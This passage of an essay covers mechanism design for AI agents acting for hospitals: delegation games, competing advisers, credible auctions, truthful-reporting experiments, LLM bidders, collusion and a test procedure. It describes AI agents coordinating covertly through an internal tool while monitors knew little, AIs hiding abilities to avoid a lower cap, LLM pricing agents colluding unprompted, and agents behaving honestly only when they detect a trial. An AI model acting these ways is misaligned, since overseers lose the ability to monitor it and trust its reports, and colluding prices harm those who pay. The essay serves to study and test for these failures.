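A designer still has to find out which menus the principals will offer. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) treats the menus of each principal's rivals as part of the agent's preferences, which turns each principal's choice into an ordinary problem with one principal. The separate solutions form an equilibrium only if the agent can break ties in a way that suits all the principals at once. The method also misses some equilibria that depend on unused options, such as the challenge above. In one application,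 one principal offers a few broad regimes and the other lets the agent choose freely within each. A hospital network might similarly offer three operating modes and leave the details of each to the ward.

### When each principal has its own agent

Each hospital could instead have its own AI system and let the systems negotiate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this arrangement. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road.

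Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. They would average 4 if they split up. This is a failure of cooperation, even if each car's goals match its passenger's exactly. If a passenger would rather see the beach, there is also a failure of control. Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into alignment and capability, and measure all four on a scale from 0 to 1.

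| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of what it could gain an agent achieves, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match their combined welfare | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best outcome |

To measure alignment, they rescale the agent's and principal's preferences to a common size and subtract half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. In the car example, the worst equilibrium averages 3 and the best outcome averages 4. If the cars average 3.5, halfway between the two, their collective capability is 0.5.

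Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best possible. If the agents' scores give all principals the same relative weight, the loss is at most

(a term for misalignment) + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)].

Here *w*\* is the agents' best average score, *w*₀ is their worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, *w*ₑ is the worst outcome given their mistakes, *CC* is collective capability, and *r* converts the agents' scores into the principals'. If the cars make no mistakes and share their passengers' preferences, the limit is 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5, which equals the passengers' loss. Collective alignment instead limits the gap between the best possible outcome and one in which everybody gets their favourite.

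The condition about relative weight matters even when both agents are fully capable and each is perfectly aligned with its own hospital. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to A and nothing to B, while another is worth 3 to B and nothing to A. If A's agent counts its hospital's gains at ten times their size, the agents' total favours the first plan by 10 to 3, so they choose it even though the second is worth more in total. In general, perfect scores guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

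Sourbut and colleagues prove that, in some games, agents that fall slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst possible outcome, even though perfect play would give everyone their favourite outcome.

They also tested the theory on randomly generated games, 25 at each step, varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, probably because coordination is easy when there are few outcomes. The theoretical limits were looser in larger games. Alignment was much easier to estimate from observed behaviour, because capability depends on how well the agents could have done, which observers may never see. The games were artificial, and each principal had exactly one agent, so the results do not cover a system that several hospitals share.

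### Competition between misaligned advisers

A designer who knows how two agents' biases are linked can use coupled rewards to correct them. Competition might have a similar effect without a designer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems whose providers all want to influence her decision.

The following numbers come from their example of a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to admit a patient, and two thirds of such patients are ill. The right decision is worth 2 to her and the wrong one 1. Two AI advisers know whether the patient is ill. The hospital's adviser gains 2 if an ill patient is admitted, 1 if a well patient is admitted, and nothing if the patient is sent home. The insurer's adviser gains 2 if a well patient is sent home, 1 if an ill patient is sent home,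 and nothing if the patient is admitted. Neither adviser's gains match the doctor's, but together they always add up to hers.

If each adviser ignores the other, the doctor learns nothing useful. The hospital's adviser stays silent, because the doctor would admit everyone anyway. The insurer's adviser says "well" for every well patient and for half of the ill ones. When the doctor hears "well", the patient is equally likely to be ill or well, and she sends the patient home.

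| | Doctor | Hospital's adviser | Insurer's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Insurer's adviser misleads, the other stays silent | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| At least one tells the whole truth | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

If each adviser takes the other into account, neither of the outcomes in the first two rows can last. The insurer's adviser would gain by telling the truth in the first, and the hospital's adviser would gain by doing so in the second. No other outcome that gives the doctor less than 2 can last either, because the advisers' gains then also add up to less than 2, and at least one adviser would gain more by telling the truth.

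The general theorem replaces the exact sum with an approximation. Suppose some weighted mix of the providers' preferences, with no negative weights, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's own preferences. Then, in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. Collina and colleagues prove this for a user who tries all the providers and picks the best one. If she keeps consulting them all, the proof needs further conditions, such as an aligned AI being able to tell her the best action.

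No choice of weights cancels a bias that all providers share. Suppose each adviser earns a further 3 for every admission. The insurer's adviser now gets 3 if both stay silent, and only 8/3 if it tells the truth. Silence is then an equilibrium, and the doctor again gets 5/3. Adding more advisers with the same bias would not help.

It may take many providers to average out their errors, even if those errors are independent. By the paper's formula, with two actions and two possible states, 254 providers are enough to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Far fewer might be enough if the weights are well chosen. But real models are trained on much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

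Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys from Americans and nine language models. For each of four groups of questions, they sampled 50 people and found the mix of models that best matched each person. The best mix consistently matched people better than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models. In a test on film ratings with 100 variants of a prompt, the best mix of variants had over 70% less squared error than the best single variant, while a simple average of the variants did worse than the best single one.

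These tests support the idea that a mix can be closer to a person than any of its parts. They support the theorem less strongly, because it needs a limit on the error for every outcome that matters and the tests measured average error. They also didn't involve providers competing for real users. In simulated competitions between up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider helped the user a lot.

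*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, considers many users with different preferences. A similar condition protects every user if providers can tailor their models to each one. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which no user learns anything useful, because a provider may withhold information from all users to stop some of them from acting on it. Three hospitals that insist on one common policy from each competing supplier would face this risk.

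### A designer who cheats

In the VCG example, a company that sold the triage system to the hospitals would keep the $50,000 that B and C pay. It could collect $68,000 by telling both of them that A had reported a value of $69,000 instead of $60,000. B and C would see nothing wrong, since A might really have reported that.

In 2020 the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called a mechanism credible if the person running it cannot gain from cheating that no single participant could detect. They proved that, in a standard auction for one object, a revenue-maximising seller has to give up one of three properties: credibility, strategyproofness, or finishing in a single round of sealed bids.

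Suppose an operator auctions a spare hospital bed for which it has no other use. The bed's value to each hospital is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Hospital A is willing to pay $900 and hospital B $600. In a sealed second-price auction, A should pay B's bid of $600. But the operator has seen A's bid, so it can invent a rival bid of $890 and charge A that instead. If the winner pays its own bid, the operator gains nothing by inventing bids, but A has a reason to bid less than the bed is worth to it.

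In a rising auction, the price starts at $500 and climbs until only one hospital remains. B drops out at $600, leaving A. The operator could invent another bidder to push the price to $700, but it does not know A's limit and, by its estimate, there is a 25% chance that A will drop out first. Inventing a bidder would bring in $525 on average, less than the $600 it can get now. The hospitals can bid honestly and the operator has no reason to cheat, but the auction takes longer.

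Other safeguards can make a sealed auction more trustworthy:

- **Publication.** If the company publishes every report, A will notice that its value is wrong. But some mechanisms are truthful only while reports stay confidential, and publication does not expose an invented hospital unless someone checks identities.
- **Audit.** An auditor can compare reports with payments in private. The hospitals then have to trust the auditor to keep checking.
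- **Cryptographic commitment.** Each bidder publishes a code that fixes its bid without revealing it, and opens it later. The operator can no longer invent a bid after seeing the real ones. It could still submit several fake bids in advance and open only the most profitable, so bidders must pay a deposit that they lose if they don't open their bids. The computer scientists Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about bidders' values, this makes a two-round auction both strategyproof and credible.

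Cryptography can even bind a designer to secret rules. Publishing a mechanism can reveal trade secrets such as the designer's costs, so *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. Participants can check, without a trusted mediator, that honesty is their best strategy and that the designer followed its rules. Such a proof cannot show that the figures entered were true, or stop the designer from announcing new rules later.

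### Who guards the guardians

Someone must also punish a designer who breaks the rules. "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", Leonid Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture, is about this problem. If a regulator watches the company, someone must watch the regulator, and the chain of guardians has to end with someone unwatched unless the guardians watch one another.

*Beyond Hurwicz* (Lancashire, 2026) disputes Hurwicz's view that incentive compatibility requires an outside enforcer. It describes repeated mechanisms in which anyone who tries to weaken enforcement must first accept a loss under uncertainty. These mechanisms depend on participants being unable to infer one another's motives from what they observe. This condition is fragile if the participants are AI agents that can compare enormous records, and someone still has to build the barriers between them.

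Kiesling's case for continuous feedback, published on Knowledge Problem, starts from an incident in which AI agents used an internal software tool as a hidden channel to coordinate for about three months, while the people monitoring them knew little about it. She contrasts the Olympic Peninsula trial, where the devices' own bids set the price, with systems in which an administrator sets the price from old costs and forecasts. Such a price lacks feedback, as does training by reward, which keeps pushing a score upwards even after the score no longer matches what people want.

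Feedback does not determine who may change the rules when circumstances change. Kiesling takes her answer from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources over long periods. Ostrom's principles include clear limits on who may use the resource, a recognised way to revise the rules, monitoring, and penalties that start small. In the hospital example, a transfer charge could rise automatically as beds fill, but someone would need authority to change the formula if it kept overloading hospital C.

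A reader's comment below the post objects that markets may be too slow. AI agents can combine two individually harmless tools to leak or delete data within microseconds, long before a market sets its next price. Liability law has the same weakness, because it acts after the damage. The reader proposes using prices to allocate computing power and permissions, and a hard technical barrier to block forbidden actions before they take effect. Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities supports this division, because fixed limits work better where a small excess is very harmful.

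The power to revise rules can also bring back the ratchet effect, in which C hides its capacity to avoid harsher terms. The hospitals could let the company change the formula for future transfers but not for reports it has already received, and require a vote of all three for any other change. They might also let any one hospital stop the system immediately, but require a majority to restart it or give it more freedom.

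The AI may likewise hide its abilities if it expects the hospitals to lower the cap in response to them. The hospitals can weaken that incentive by fixing in advance how far a given test result may lower the cap, but they must then keep to that limit even if the result alarms them.

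## Testing whether people and models report truthfully

Even when a mechanism has been proved to make honesty the best strategy, many people don't recognise that it is, including when the stakes are high and the organisers tell them repeatedly. AI agents that report on people's behalf make different mistakes, and the most capable ones now make few. A designer therefore has to test a mechanism on the people or AI agents that will use it.

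### Applicants who misreport at their own cost

Much of the evidence comes from deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching applicants to places such as medical training posts. Each applicant ranks programmes and first applies to her favourite. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices until there are no more rejections. A rejection never hurts an applicant's chances at her next choice, so the procedure is strategyproof for applicants, meaning that an applicant gains nothing by misreporting her preferences.

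Researchers can rarely see misreporting in real matches because they don't know what applicants truly want. Israel's graduate programmes in psychology are an exception because some offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. The scholarship has no conditions and applicants' rankings stay secret, so they have little reason to prefer the unfunded version. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 672 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme with scholarships, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*. In 130 of them (19.3%), the applicant ranked the unfunded version higher or left out the funded one. The organisers had told applicants many times that a false ranking could only hurt them.

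Only 3 to 10 of these applicants lost a scholarship as a result, because most would not have won one anyway. When researchers later surveyed 53 of the people who had misreported, only 29 admitted it, so asking participants whether they were honest is a poor test. The most common explanations for misreporting were that their chances were slim or that they hoped to improve them.

In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 American medical students just after the students had submitted their rankings for the real match. Each student ranked five imaginary programmes worth between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards, and the researchers applied the same matching procedure as the real match. The 23.3% of students who failed to list all five in order of value earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the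 others. Misreporting explains only part of this gap, because the researchers had randomly assigned test scores, and low scores both reduced earnings and made misreporting more common. Distrust of the organisers probably does not explain the misreporting, since 97.3% of the students trusted them to run the real match honestly.

*Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) reports that 11% of college applicants in Hungary pass up a free chance at a tuition waiver. This changes the outcome in 12.3% to 18.7% of those cases, or for one or two of every hundred applicants, and costs them $6,600 on average. The results suggest that people make such mistakes more often when they expect to lose little. That limits the damage to the match, but the rankings can still mislead a designer who uses them to learn what people want. If hospital A leaves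 a shared scanner off its list because it expects never to get it, the designer will underestimate the demand for scanners.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, but laboratory bidders often don't. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), 39% of 460 bids were above the bidder's value and only 18% matched the best strategy, even though the seller had to follow the rules. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), average bids exceeded values by 15% to 35%, depending on the version of the auction.

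People do much better in auctions where the price rises and they only have to decide when to drop out than in sealed-bid auctions. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which the final price equalled the second-highest value in 76% of rising-price auctions, but in no more than 20% of sealed-bid ones. In theory, the two formats should produce the same result.

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li calls a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying honest.

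Suppose a spare bed is worth $600 to hospital B. In a sealed auction, B might bid $700 and win at a price of $400, gaining $200, or it might bid $600 and lose, gaining nothing. The best result of exaggerating is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. To see that honesty is still best, B has to compare the two bids case by case and notice that whenever $700 would win at a price of $400, $600 would too.

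A rising auction requires no such comparison. B gains nothing by dropping out at $500, and staying in until $600 cannot make it worse off. Once the price passes $600, staying in can only lead to a loss.

Li tested the theory on 144 students in groups of four. Each group first took part in a series of auctions, with either sealed bids or a rising price. The students then formed new groups and divided four cash prizes, either by submitting rankings in advance or by taking turns picking from the remaining prizes.

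| | Sealed bids or rankings | Rising price or picking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games that did not end as honest play would | 36% | 7% |

The stakes in the prize games were small, but raising them made little difference. In a single round with 404 other participants and prizes twelve times as large, the failure rates were 40% and 8%.

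Li also proved that obviously strategyproof rules are exactly the rules a designer can credibly run when each participant can check only its own dealings with the designer. This helps explain why a rising auction both guides bidders toward honest bids and restrains an operator who might invent bids.

Some useful rules have no obviously strategyproof version, and deferred acceptance has one only for certain patterns of priorities among applicants. Part of the benefit of obviously strategyproof rules may come from how they are presented, since people bid more truthfully in a sealed auction when the organisers merely describe it as a rising clock.

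### What a better description achieves

A designer who cannot change the procedure can try to explain it better. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) proposes describing the procedure to each participant in two steps. First, the other participants' reports determine a menu of results she could get. Then she gets the one she ranked highest. Her own ranking cannot change the menu, so she has no reason to misstate it.

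In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested five descriptions on 542 people. They measured how well participants understood that ranking honestly could not hurt them, and how often participants then ranked four prizes honestly.

| Description | Average score for understanding | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
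| Traditional account of the procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with full details of how to calculate it | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the details | 71% | 59% |

After learning the traditional account, 76% of participants worked out an example correctly at the first attempt, but the group as a whole understood the incentives hardly better than people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description improved understanding much more than it improved behaviour. Among participants who scored above roughly 75% to 80% for understanding, rates of honest ranking were mostly between 80% and 100%, compared with about 50% for everyone else. A designer could therefore quiz hospital managers before they use the system and give more training to those who score below that level. The experiment doesn't prove that the training would work, since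 people who understand the rules may differ in other ways.

### Language models as bidders

Hospitals may leave the reporting to AI agents, which could make the human mistakes irrelevant. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They chose models that could follow the task but still made mistakes. All four tended to bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much.

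| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Before each bid, the model wrote a short plan. In the sealed auctions, the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. That would make sense if the winner paid its own bid, but in these auctions the winner paid the second-highest bid.

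The wording of the instructions mattered too. With the standard wording, sealed bids missed the true value by $3.20 on average, counting errors in both directions. The error fell to $1.95 when Zhu and colleagues added that a bid decides whether you win and not what you pay, and to $1.29 when they explained what happens after winning and after losing. Both improvements narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for all twenty wordings tested. Telling the models to think about their opponents raised the error by $0.76, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71.

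The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. Bids improved after the reminder about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. When the instructions asked for reasoning about the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve overall. A hospital should therefore check what its agent reports, even when the agent gives a sensible-sounding reason for it.

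More capable models have largely stopped making these mistakes. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) found in *STEER* that GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 14 models, did no better than random guessing on questions about the best response to another player. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that GPT-5-mini, a later model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory predicts in sealed auctions where each bidder knew its own value. Zhu and colleagues also report that stronger models already bid close to their true values in second-price auctions.

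This is good news only if the rules reward honesty, because greater capability removes accidental misreports but makes profitable ones more likely. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid and values are equally likely to be anywhere from zero up to some maximum, each of three bidders should in theory bid two thirds of its value. A model that follows the theory will therefore understate its value by a third. Under the averaging rule for the triage system, such a model would work out that hospital B should ask for 20 when it wants 40.

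Each agent in these experiments was also told exactly what the item was worth. A hospital's agent would first have to find that out from the hospital, much as the AI proxies in combinatorial auctions question their bidders, and it could make mistakes in doing so.

### A market run by AI agents

An auction tests a single decision, but an agent in a market also has to find partners, ask questions and negotiate. Microsoft Research built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation where AI agents do this for invented customers and businesses. The leading models of 2025 came close to the highest possible total benefit, but only when search worked ideally, and their results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

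If the hospitals' agents behaved like this, the hospital with the fastest software would fill its beds first, even if another could treat the patients better. Nobody would have lied, so a test for false reports alone would not detect the problem. The designer could reduce it by collecting offers for a few minutes and then showing them together in random order.

### Collusion between agents

Agents that each report sensibly on their own may still learn to keep prices high together. Suppose hospitals A and C rent out spare beds through AI agents. The network needs ten beds a week and will pay up to $300 for each, and a bed costs either hospital $100. If both agents ask for $300, they split the business and each hospital makes a profit of $1,000 a week. If one agent asks for slightly less, its hospital gets all the business and makes nearly $2,000 that week, but the other agent then cuts its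 price to $100 for good and neither hospital makes a profit after that.

Let δ be how much an agent values a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is worth 1,000 + 1,000δ + 1,000δ² + …, which equals 1,000/(1 − δ). This is at least 2,000 if δ is at least 1/2. With *n* hospitals sharing the business equally, δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, so more competitors make collusion harder. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because each can tell what the other is doing from its prices.

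Older pricing algorithms could reach collusive outcomes, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Language models can start from ordinary written instructions. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer published the first experiments on collusion between pricing agents based on language models. Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went.

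Most early experiments used identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines agents that differ, using the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that these differences make collusion fragile. One reason, in the bed example, is that if C's agent has a δ of 0.4, half the business is worth only $1,667 to it in the long run, so it undercuts. Variety does not always prevent collusion, because C's agent no longer gains by undercutting if A's agent is patient enough to let it have 60% of the business.

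All of this evidence comes from simulated markets, so it shows that language models can collude but not how often they do so in real ones.

### A test procedure for the hospitals

The hospitals can look for these failures before and after they adopt a rule, starting with the cheapest tests.

**1. The designer can calculate the gain from the best single lie.** Each hospital's ideal is 20, 40, 60 or 80, and it can request any whole number from 0 to 100. A computer can try all 101 requests for each ideal against the 16 combinations of ideals that the other two hospitals might have, which makes 6,464 cases. Under the averaging rule, if the others are honest, a hospital with an ideal of 40 reduces its expected harm from 156 to 111 by asking for 20. One with an ideal of 20 gains the most, reducing its expected harm from 511 to 289 by asking for 0. Under the median rule, no lie reduces a hospital's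 expected harm. When a report must give a value for every bundle that can be made from thirty items, no computer can try every possible report. The designer can only search for lies that help, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

**2. Gain from joint lies.** Under VCG, neither B nor C can gain by lying alone, but both can gain by exaggerating together, so VCG passes the first test and fails this one. The test should count the pair's total gain, because one hospital could compensate the other. It should also cover the case where a single hospital registers under two names.

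**3. Simulate the rule with varied agents.** The designer should include agents that report honestly, agents that exaggerate and agents that answer carelessly. The designer should also include capable agents from several developers, each instructed to get the most for its own hospital. The simulation needs to cover several versions of these instructions and run for many rounds, because collusion depends on future rewards. It should also vary the deadlines. In a simulated online marketplace, Shah and colleagues found that models placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period if the auction closed at a fixed time, but 7% if late bids extended it.

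Simulated agents can also help to choose a format for human managers, within limits. Shah and colleagues compared the behaviour of five models in seven auction settings with published results on people. Three large models without extended reasoning did badly in many of the formats that people find difficult, but their errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. GPT-5-mini made too few mistakes to show which formats are difficult, and the small model Llama-3-8B ranked the formats in the opposite order to people. The designer should therefore use the strongest models to look for profitable lies and weaker ones to look for confusing formats, after checking that the weaker ones reproduce known human results. Running more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o cost less than $400.

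**4. A small trial with real managers can reveal misreports.** The designer can give managers artificial preferences and pay them according to the result, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek did with the students, so that every misreport is visible. The designer can also add to the real system a choice with an obvious answer, such as the same spare nurse with or without travel costs paid. Even if none of 30 managers in a trial misreports, the true rate could still be about 10%.

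**5. Watch the reports once the system is running.** Three signs deserve attention.

| Sign | Failure it may point to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports cluster at 0 and 100 | Exaggeration pays | The hospitals really want extreme settings |
| Different agents give identical answers | Collusion, or agreement on an empty answer | The right answer is obvious |
| Hospitals leave | Taking part costs them more than it brings | A hospital has closed its emergency department |

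The designer can often tell these explanations apart. If extreme reports disappear when the hospitals switch from the average to the median, exaggeration probably caused them, because changing the rule should not change what a hospital wants. If agents also give identical answers about a software update that an expert knows to be poor, they are not reporting what they see. They may be colluding or sharing a model's mistakes, and replacing one of them with an agent from another developer can help the designer find out which. If the hospitals with the most spare capacity leave first, the payments for taking diverted patients are probably too low.

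These tests cannot show what a hospital wants. If A wants a caution level of 40 but consistently reports 20, its record looks the same as that of a hospital that wants 20. A trial also cannot rule out that an agent reports honestly only when it recognises that it is in a trial. The results apply only to the agents that took part, so the hospitals should repeat the simulation whenever one of them changes the model behind its agent.
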